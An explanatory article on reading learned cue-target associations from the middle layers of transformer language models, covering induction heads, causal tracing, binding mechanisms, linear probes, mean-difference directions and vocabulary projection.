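# Reading learned associations from the middle layers of language models, and how those layers differ from the output

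## What is a learned association, and what does it mean to read one from a layer?

A language model is a neural network that estimates which token is likely to come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model writes by adding one at a time. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into predictions, until it predicts its training text well. Much of what the model learns consists of links between items. For example, it gives "Obama" a high probability after "Barack", and "Budapest" a high probability after "The capital of Hungary is". A learned association is a link by which one item, the cue (Hungary), leads the model to another, the target (Budapest).

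Anyone can test a model for an association from outside by supplying the cue and checking whether the target follows. The model computes its answer in stages called layers, and anyone with access to the weights can record the numbers at every layer. Reading an association from a layer means finding evidence of the link in those numbers rather than in the answer.

### From tokens to probabilities

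Most large language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe each part of the design in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The example here is the incomplete sentence "The capital of Hungary is", assuming each word is a single token.

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary token. At this point, the vector for "Hungary" is the same in every sentence. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives about 50,000 vocabulary tokens and 768 numbers per token as typical sizes for a small model. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers.

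The layers then add context. Each has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: for the token "is", it assigns a weight to every position up to and including "is" itself, forms a weighted mix of what those positions hold, and adds the mix to the vector at "is". This is how information about Hungary can reach the end of the sentence. The feed-forward part handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and again adds the result. For a single position, layer $\ell$ therefore computes

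$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. Nothing in the formula replaces the old vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream, and treat it as a channel through which layers pass information to later ones. A middle layer is any layer well inside the network, roughly between a quarter and three quarters of its depth. In a model with 32 layers, that means layers 8 to 24.

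Attention only runs backwards, so the hidden state at "Hungary" can contain information about "capital" but not about "is", which comes later. Only the final position has access to the whole prompt. When a cue and then a target appear for the first time, the target's hidden state can reflect the cue, but not the reverse.

After the last layer the model turns the hidden state at "is" into a prediction. It first rescales the vector (a step called normalisation). Every token in the vocabulary also has an output vector, as long as the hidden state, and the product of the two is that token's score. Papers usually call these scores logits, and the full set of output vectors the unembedding matrix. A function called softmax then converts scores $s$ into probabilities that sum to one:

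$$P(t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a toy model with one layer, two numbers per token and no normalisation. The token "is" starts as (0.5, 0.5). Attention adds (1, 0) from the "Hungary" position, and the feed-forward part adds (0.5, 0.5), so the last hidden state is (2, 1). The output vectors are (1, 1) for "Budapest", (1, −1) for "Vienna" and (−1, 2) for "banana". Multiplying the hidden state by each output vector, number by number, and adding the products gives "Budapest" a score of 2 + 1 = 3, "Vienna" 2 − 1 = 1 and "banana" −2 + 2 = 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

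### Three things that go by the name of output

In the literature, "the output" can mean the last hidden state, the next-token probabilities or the generated text. How competent a model looks can depend heavily on which one is measured.

Turning a model's probabilities into text requires a rule for choosing tokens. The model's operator may sample at random according to the probabilities, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that such a rule can make the best local choice and still miss the answer that the model scores highest overall. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Suppose a model gives "San" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of a city's name, and "New" 0.4. If "San" is then followed by "Francisco"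 or "Diego" with equal probability, each of those cities has a probability of 0.25. If "York" follows "New" with probability 0.9, New York has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "San", so it cannot produce New York, even though New York is more probable than either of the other cities.

An experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much a model's text, scores and hidden states can differ. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, 1,200 logical conclusions to check against their premises. Half were valid, and half contained one change that broke the logic. The model scored YES above NO in every case, so it always answered YES and its text was right 50% of the time. But the gap between the two scores tended to be wider when the conclusion was valid. Given one valid and one broken conclusion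 at random, the valid one had the wider gap about 89% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A classifier that used the hidden states of a middle layer did even better, reaching 96% on the same measure.

The hidden states contained more than the output did, by 46 points when compared with the text and by about 8 when compared with the scores. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one measures information that the scores lack.

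Text can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with the scores. When Villuri and colleagues ran the larger Qwen3-8B on the same task, 113 of its 1,200 free answers contained neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy was 85% on the free answers and 94% when they restricted its choice to those two tokens.

Studies that compare middle layers with "the output" often mean different things by it, so a claim that middle layers hold more than the output is incomplete unless it specifies which output. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compares middle layers with the last layer's hidden states, using both as numerical summaries of a text for tasks such as classification and clustering. It does not use the model's own answers. Gekhman and colleagues compare hidden states with measures built from token probabilities. Another option is to ask the model in words what it would predict,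 which *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compares with reading the probabilities directly.

### Associations from the weights and from the prompt

A learned association is a link that training stored in a model's weights, such as the link from Hungary to Budapest. The prompt "The capital of Hungary is" doesn't mention Budapest, so the link must come from the weights. Elhage and colleagues describe the simplest case, a transformer with no layers. It can only multiply a token's starting vector by the output vectors, which is enough to store the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

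An in-context association comes from the prompt alone. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model that continues with "London" is using a link that contradicts its training. Its weights have not changed, which *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) identifies as the distinguishing feature of in-context learning. The link exists only in the numbers the model computes while processing this prompt, so given a new prompt without the false sentence, the model links Poland to Warsaw again. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls what is stored in the weights parametric memory and what is held in the computed states activation memory.

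*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the distinction with a small mathematical model that combines two predictors. One uses only the query, the item to complete, and has a stored answer for each. The other uses only the answers that appear in the context, and favours those whose cues resemble the query. For every input, the model gives more weight to the predictor with the better estimated performance on that input. Items that recur often in training get reliable stored answers. When there are many different items and each is rare, the predictor that uses the context does better.

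In a real transformer, associations stored in the weights are harder to separate from information in the prompt, because the model learns to use the prompt during training. A test can still isolate either source. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trains a two-layer transformer on sequences of four token pairs followed by a query, with a vocabulary of 16 common and 64 rare tokens. One test uses only rare tokens, so the model can get the answer only from the pairs in the sequence. The other uses only common tokens and omits the relevant pair, so the model can get the answer only from its weights.

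Outside such designs, the two kinds of association compete. Fouilhé and colleagues built 47,299 prompts like the Polish one, covering 218 countries, and ran them on 31 models. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time. Rephrasing the question, or putting unrelated text between the false statement and the question, could shift this rate by tens of percentage points. A single answer is therefore poor evidence about which associations a model has available, since a model that answers "London" may still link Poland to Warsaw.

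### The simplest test of learning

To watch an association form, it helps to use a pair that the model has no reason to connect beforehand. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, adapted a design from memory research in which people see the same pairs of images over and over. Their version repeats two tokens, x and y, and stops after x:

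x y x y x

If the model has learned to associate the cue x with the target y, it should now produce y. In general, the prompt shows the pair $r-1$ times and then x once more, which makes $2r-1$ tokens, so the sequence above has $r=3$. The prompt contains no instructions and no spaces or punctuation between the tokens. One of the pairs for Gemma2-9b was "politics" and "Shown", which gives the prompt "politicsShownpoliticsShownpolitics".

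Kolling and colleagues ran the task on six open models with between 1 and 9 billion weights. Gemma2-9b was right 98% of the time at $r=3$, after seeing each pair twice. Llama3.2-1b reached 96% at $r=5$. Llama2-7b was the weakest, with 87% at $r=8$ and a peak of 90% at $r=30$. The other five reached 100% at some point.

A correct y shows that the model has used the prompt, because its training offers little reason to expect "Shown" after "politics". It is weaker evidence that the model has linked those two tokens in particular, because with only one pair in the sequence, the model could succeed by repeating whatever token came two places earlier, without using x as a cue. A sequence that mixed several pairs in random order would rule that out. But the simple format has an advantage for studying layers, because the same two tokens recur under nearly identical conditions, so one can compare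 their hidden states from one repetition to the next.

### Comparing hidden states, and reading a link from them

The standard measure for such comparisons is cosine similarity. It looks at the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The bottom is one vector's length times the other's. If $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$, the product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling $b$ to (8, 6) doubles both the product and the length of $b$, so the similarity is still 0.96. The vectors $a$ and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their product is −12 + 12 = 0 and their similarity is 0. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. Kolling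 and colleagues apply this measure to the hidden states of x and y in the last layer. Their main quantity is representational change, the similarity after learning minus the similarity before.

The model produces y after x when the last hidden state at x has a large product with the output vector of y. The hidden state at y is used to predict the next x in the repeating sequence. A model could therefore have learned the pair perfectly even if its hidden states at x and y pointed in quite different directions, so similarity between those states is not the same as the association.

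Reading a link from a layer can mean either of two things. One is measuring how similar the states of the cue and target are, using cosine similarity. The other is testing whether the state at the cue already identifies the target, by trying to extract the target with a probe (a small model trained to predict some property from hidden states) or with vocabulary projection (applying the output vectors to an earlier layer).

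A layer can contain a link that the model's answer does not show. Elhage and colleagues found that the output vectors mostly interact with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so a link stored in the remaining dimensions may barely change the token scores. Even a link that does change the scores can be missing from the answer if a later layer deletes it or another token scores higher.

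## How does a model link a cue to its target as it passes through the layers?

A probe can find the link between a cue and its target only at token positions and layers where the model has already computed it. Those positions and layers depend on whether the pair is repeated in the prompt, appears among many other pairs there, or is a fact stored in the weights.

### Repeated pairs and induction heads

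The attention part of each layer has several parallel heads, each with its own weights. A head computes a query vector from the hidden state at the current position and a key vector from the hidden state at each position up to and including the current one. The larger the dot product of the query and a position's key, the more that position contributes to what the head adds to the current hidden state.

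Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads in different layers that can continue a repeated pair. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the state of the token after it. In a later layer, an induction head gives most weight to positions whose predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token that stands there. In x y x y x, this happens as follows:

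1. The previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. The y's at positions 2 and 4 now carry the mark "after x", and the x's at positions 3 and 5 carry the mark "after y".
2. At position 5 the current token is x, so the induction head's query matches the mark "after x". The head puts its weight on positions 2 and 4.
3. Both of those positions hold y. The head adds a vector to the state at position 5 that raises the score of y.

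One layer would not be enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that y and the later x share no information at the start, so a query from x can't match anything in y until an earlier layer has marked y as following x. The task doesn't need feed-forward parts.

The link therefore appears first in the target's state, and the cue's state contains the prediction y only from the induction head's layer onwards. But the cue at position 5 also carries the mark "after y", because the token before it is y. A probe that finds y in the cue's state may therefore have detected the preceding token rather than the predicted one. The sequence x y a b x avoids this problem because the token before the last x is b.

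The sequence x y x gives the circuit enough information to copy y, but the models that Kolling and colleagues tested often needed more repetitions. One likely reason is that copying only raises the score of y, which must still be higher than the score of every other token in the vocabulary.

Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for induction heads only in small models. When they removed these heads, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models they had mainly correlations. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, have since run removal experiments on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion weights. To find the induction heads, they gave each model 1,000 tokens followed by the same 1,000 again, and scored every head by

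$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \alpha(N+k,\; k+1)$$

where $N$ is 1,000 and $\alpha(p, q)$ is the attention weight that position $p$ gives to position $q$. For the short sequence A B C A B C, $N$ is 3, and the score is the average of two weights: from the second A to the first B, and from the second B to the first C. A head that always put its full weight on the right token would score 1.

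They then gave the models 500 words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it the first time. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.42% with the strongest induction head removed and 0.02% with 100 removed. In Mistral it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. Removing 100 other heads at random usually raised the probability. Llama barely favoured the next word even before any heads were removed, although its heads had higher induction scores on average than Qwen's, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will favour the word that came next earlier in the text.

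The result was clearer on a different task, predicting synthetic sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights performed at chance level without their induction heads, while a model with 3 billion weights became much worse but stayed above chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that the circuit grows more complex in larger models but works on the same principle.

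The circuit is spread across the layers. Bajaj and colleagues found that removing induction heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from throughout the model. So there is no single layer where we should expect a probe to find the target of a repeated pair.

Many words consist of several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head that copies whole words and attends to their last tokens. When the researchers removed the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. A model can thus link a cue to the meaning of a target as well as to its exact tokens. If a word has several tokens, the last one is probably the best place to read the link.

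### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what information a hidden state holds. Researchers copy the state from one run of the model into another and check whether the answer changes. Removing a head, by contrast, shows only whether the answer depends on that head.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. It takes three runs:

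1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record every hidden state. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens that name the Space Needle. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the patched run, they add the same noise but replace one hidden state with its clean copy, for example the state at the last token of "Needle" in layer 15. The later layers then continue from there as usual.

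The indirect effect of a state is the probability that it restores:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{patched}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If the patch brought the probability back to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399. That one state would then contain enough information about the Space Needle for the later layers to recover much of the answer. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the information may be spread over several states, none of which is enough alone. Researchers often copy states from several adjacent layers at once (ten in the Space Needle example), which makes the location less precise.

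The copied state can also come from a different prompt. If the answer then changes, the new answer shows what kind of information the state carried.

### Many pairs in one prompt

A prompt might list four pairs, "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and then ask what Tim loves. Simply copying the token that followed "Tim" earlier would give "loves" instead of "tea". The model has to carry information from the question to the final position, and that information has to identify the right pair.

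Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine three mechanisms to retrieve the target. In the positional mechanism, which was the standard explanation, the final token position carries the pair's position in the list. If the question is about Tim and Tim is in the fourth pair, the model retrieves the drink or food from the fourth pair. In the lexical mechanism, the final token position carries the cue, Tim, and the model retrieves whatever goes with Tim. In the reflexive mechanism, it carries a pointer to the target, and the model retrieves the token it points to.

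A pointer from a word to itself helps a model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" In "Tim loves tea", information about tea cannot reach the earlier state at "Tim", so the model cannot find "Tim" by searching for a state that contains tea. It can instead copy the pointer to "Tim" forwards into the state at "tea", pick it up when "tea" recurs in the question, and follow it back to "Tim".

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers copied the final position's state from a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The answer to that prompt is "pie". Inserted into the first prompt, the copied state leads to a different answer under each mechanism:

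| Mechanism | What the copied state picks out | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |
| No effect | nothing new | tea |

They ran such tests on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion weights, using prompts with up to 20 groups of two or three items. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten.

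Position almost alone determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from neighbouring groups. There the model relied mainly on the other two mechanisms, mostly the reflexive one when the target came first in its group and mostly the lexical one when it came last.

To check whether three mechanisms are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group $i$:

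$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive information point to. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also favours the neighbours of $i_P$, and the curve is wider when $i_P$ is in the middle. Each of the other two terms favours only one group. For Gemma-2-2b-it, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that uses only position to pick a single group scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

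The layer at which retrieval happens matters most to anyone who wants to read the link. In Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers, the final position carried information about which item to retrieve in layers 16 to 18. The researchers then changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. When they copied the state just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to in the first prompt. When they copied it one layer later, the model did answer "cod", because the state had changed from a pointer to the answer within that single layer.

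The information reaches the final position from earlier tokens. In the same model, the items' own tokens held the reflexive pointer in layers 6 to 12, and the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19. For questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?", much of the information reaches the final position through the word "medicine". Blocking attention from the final position to that word in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Blocking attention to the next token as well reduced it to 8%.

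*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) found that positional information takes the same form across prompts. Zhou gave Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth". For each list, Zhou took the final hidden state for a question about the second fact and subtracted the final hidden state for a question about the first. Zhou calls the average of these differences over many lists an ordinal vector, a direction that represents "second fact instead of first".

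Zhou then added such vectors to the final state for lists of four facts with new names and foods. This switched Qwen to the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect.

The vectors encode a fact's position in the list rather than a name's. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the model's state for the question was closer to the typical state for the fact's position than to the typical state for the name's position.

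Zhou concludes that models address facts by order of mention. The evidence is strong for short lists in Qwen but weaker elsewhere. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, for example, the vector redirected Llama in only 14% of cases. Zhou's lists also had at most eight facts, so most facts were near one end of the list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that position dominates. The two sets of results are consistent, since Zhou found that the states for later facts lie closer together, which would make positions in the middle of a long list easier to confuse.

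Both papers also found a similar order of events at the final position. In Zhou's models, the state first mainly reflected the name in the question, then the place of the fact in the list, and finally the requested food. In Gemma, the last step was abrupt. On one set of prompts, adding the ordinal vector at layer 22 redirected 44% of answers, but adding it at layer 23 redirected none. Copying in a whole state from another list at layer 23 made the model start with the first token of that list's answer in 67% of cases. The stages still overlap, because the requested food already explained 43% of the variation between Gemma's states at layer 22.

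### Facts stored in the weights

For a fact stored in the weights, attention has no target in the prompt to copy. An early proposal for where such facts come from is the title of *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). It rewrites the feed-forward part as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\,V$$

where $x$ is the input, $f$ is the non-linear function, and $K$ and $V$ are the two matrices. Each row of $K$ is a key, which the layer compares with $x$. The better the match, the more of the corresponding row of $V$, the value, it adds to the state. The paper's conjecture was that keys match patterns in the text and that values favour the tokens likely to follow. These keys are fixed weights, unlike those of an attention head, which depend on the prompt.

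Meng and colleagues tested the idea by tracing 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject (the cue, such as "Space Needle") lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring states at the final position also had large effects, but in the last layers, where attention mattered more.

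Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out what happens between those two sites. They studied GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, and described three steps:

1. The feed-forward parts of early layers enrich the state at the subject's last token with many related facts. When the researchers applied the output vectors to this state in GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were words that Wikipedia uses in connection with it. Switching off early feed-forward parts cut this share by about 88%, and switching off attention by less than 30%.
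2. Information about the relation, such as "is in the city of", reaches the final position.
3. Attention heads in upper layers extract the matching fact from the subject's state. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

In 68% of queries, the attention output at the final position had the eventual answer as its top token in at least one layer. Just before such an extraction, projecting the subject's state onto the vocabulary ranked the answer only about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens. The subject's state contains a broad set of facts, and the target need not stand out until the relation selects it. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout recovers the answer better from the subject's tokens in deeper layers than from their starting vectors, which also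 supports the idea of gradual enrichment.

Newer tests mostly confirm the two sites. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found effects in early layers at the subject's tokens and in later layers at the final position in every text model it tested. In models adapted to take images, it found only the later site. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in four models, including two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

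The role of attention at the early site is less settled. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models. Early feed-forward parts mattered most in GPT models and most Llama models, but in Qwen models early attention mattered too. The size of attention's effect depended on the test. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, but holding attention at its corrupted values in the most important layer reduced recovery by 8%, compared with 84% for feed-forward parts. When they blocked attention completely in five adjacent early layers, far fewer words related to the subject appeared among the top tokens.

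Early attention may just combine the tokens of a name such as "Space Needle", which a model must do before it can look anything up. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) offered that explanation for a similar effect in GPT-J, and a result in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits it. Restoring attention in the first layer alone gave a recovery score of 0.24, restoring the next eight feed-forward parts alone gave 0.78, and restoring both gave 0.94. Early attention could play the same role in Qwen, although Choe and colleagues leave the cause open.

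These results don't show that a fact is stored in one particular layer. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris with three wordings of the prompt, the peak shifted between layers 12, 16 and 20 depending on the wording. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* had already found that the layer where tracing locates a fact barely predicts which layer's weights are best to change to alter that fact.

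Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that a fact needs. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer from which they could freeze Merkel's state and still get the answer "German". Then they replaced states in the remaining layers with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates, and kept only the layers that the answer required. In their illustration, the path runs through layers 4 and 8 and skips those in between.

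In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, retrieving most facts required several layers, but not a consecutive run, and usually finished in the early to middle layers. Most facts also had at least one alternative path, which was longer and deeper than the first. The model may therefore have a fact even if a probe fails to find it at one layer, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model retrieved the fact at that layer.

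### How the two kinds of association differ

Associations stored in the weights differ most clearly from in-context ones in token position. The weights can supply information about Seattle to the state at "Needle" the first time the name appears. An in-context association first exists at the later item of the pair and reaches the cue only when the cue appears again. If the cue is in a question, the final position may be a better place to look for the association than the cue itself.

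Recalling a stored fact and linking items in a prompt also involve different layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing experiment on Gemma-2-2B and found that feed-forward parts mattered most, relative to attention, in layers 3 to 10. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned version of the same model and found most binding information at the items' tokens in layers 12 to 19 and at the final position in layers 16 to 18. The tasks and methods differed, so the exact gap means little. But the order makes sense, because a model can look up a stored fact as soon as it has assembled the name, while linking items across a prompt takes several rounds of attention.

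*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions in which a date in the prompt determines which of several stored facts is correct. In four models, the date influenced the answer by two routes. It changed the hidden state at the subject to match the year in question, and it also reached the final position directly, where feed-forward layers turned it into a preference for the right answer. The effects of the two routes added together, and the models used both for most questions. A probe that read only the hidden state at the subject would miss the direct route.

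## How can a learned pair be read out of a middle layer?

Researchers read hidden states in six main ways. Some methods produce the target directly, so they could return "Budapest" from the middle-layer state at "Hungary". Others can only compare candidates that the researcher supplies. The methods also differ in how much training they need, and they can give conflicting readings of the same state.

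### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the cue's hidden state $h$ at one layer and gives a probability for each target $t$ on a fixed list:

$$P(t \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)_t$$

Here $W$ has one row of weights per target, and $b$ one number per target. Researchers run the model on many prompts and record the state at the same token and layer each time. They then adjust $W$ and $b$, but not the language model, until the probe predicts the right targets. Finally, they test the probe on states not used in training, and train a new probe for the next layer.

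Linear probes come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which applied them to networks that classify images. The method assumes that a weighted sum of the numbers in the state can tell the targets apart, so a probe may fail even when the information is there in another form. A successful probe may also have learned the task by itself, so researchers train probes on scrambled labels as a control.

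Learned pairs pose a further problem because each target often has only one cue. Researchers can then test a probe trained to output "Budapest" only on more prompts about Hungary, and it can pass by detecting Hungary. It would do just as well if its label were "class 17" instead of "Budapest", so its success doesn't show that the state contains anything about Budapest.

One solution is to use targets that many cues share, such as continents or sports, and to test the probe on cues it wasn't trained on. This requires many pairs. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on facts about 100 invented people, but often only three to five people had the same favourite food or sport, which was too few to train a probe.

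Another solution is to predict the target's output vector instead of a label. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* fits a separate probe for each relation by minimising

$$1 - \cos(Ws + b,\; u_t)$$

where $s$ is the hidden state at the subject and $u_t$ is the output vector of the answer's first token. The probe's prediction is then compared with the output vectors of the whole vocabulary, so it could in principle name a target that never appeared in its training.

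The paper tested these probes on subjects held out of training. Each answer scored 1 point if the right token ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on. The average score at the best layer was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Always guessing the most common answer scored much lower. Since $W$ can only turn and stretch the state, the subject's state must already contain something close to the answer's output vector.

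### The difference between two means

The second method needs hidden states for right pairs, such as "Budapest is in Hungary", and for wrong ones, such as "Budapest is in Poland". It subtracts one average from the other:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5, which occurs when the product is positive, counts as right. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this method, called mass-mean probing, using the state at the full stop of each statement.

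The rule works only if the researcher first subtracts the states' overall average from each state. Suppose the right states average (5, 3) and the wrong ones average (5, 1). Then $\theta$ is (0, 2), and the average wrong state has a positive product with it, 2. Subtracting the midpoint, (5, 2), changes the products to 2 for the average right state and −2 for the average wrong one.

A probe's weights also form a direction, but it may not be the direction in which right and wrong states differ. Suppose truth affects only the first number in the state, while sentence length affects the first and the second. A probe will still use the second number to cancel out the effect of length on the first, so its weights will point partly along a dimension that truth doesn't affect.

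This also makes the weights less stable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. For Llama 3.1 8B, their weights had a median cosine similarity of 0.82, while the mean differences from the same data had a similarity of 0.99.

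*The Geometry of Truth* compared the two directions by adding each to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states for false statements. The mean difference moved the model 77% of the way to treating them as true, and the probe's direction only 13%. In the 70B model the figures were 58% and 55%, so the advantage may depend on the model. To classify new examples of the same kind, the paper replaces $\theta \cdot h$ with $\theta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}h$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the dimensions vary together within each group. This restores the probe's tilt, which improves classification.

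Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, take the difference separately for each question before averaging:

$$d_i = \tilde h(Q_i, A_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde h(Q_i, w_{ik})$$

Here $A_i$ is the right answer to question $Q_i$, the $w_{ik}$ are $K$ wrong answers, and $\tilde h$ is the state at the end of the answer, scaled to length 1. The subtraction cancels everything that depends only on the question. Subtracting the state for an empty answer would be simpler, but it would leave in the effect of adding any answer at all. Averaging $d_i$ over 50 questions gives the direction, and the method picks the candidate whose state has the largest dot product with it. The method can therefore only identify a target that is on the list of candidates.

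The meaning of the direction is less certain. *The Geometry of Truth* found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction for statements placing cities in countries was nearly perpendicular to the direction for their negations, although the two were opposite in earlier layers. The paper suggests that the states may partly encode "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China, which is present whether a sentence affirms or denies that Beijing is in China.

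This is a confound in a study of truth, but it may be what a researcher studying learned pairs wants. Averaging the difference between matched and mismatched pairs over affirmed and negated statements should isolate it. A matched pair makes an affirmed statement true and a negated statement false, so the effects of truth would roughly cancel.

### Vocabulary projection and its corrections

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced vocabulary projection in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last:

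$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

$U$ contains the output vectors and norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with no training or list of candidates needed. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that the last hidden state is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, and that the projection sets those additions to zero.

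The projection can work because layers add to the hidden state, so information often stays in roughly the same directions, though nothing guarantees this. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, in which case the projection would show nonsense.

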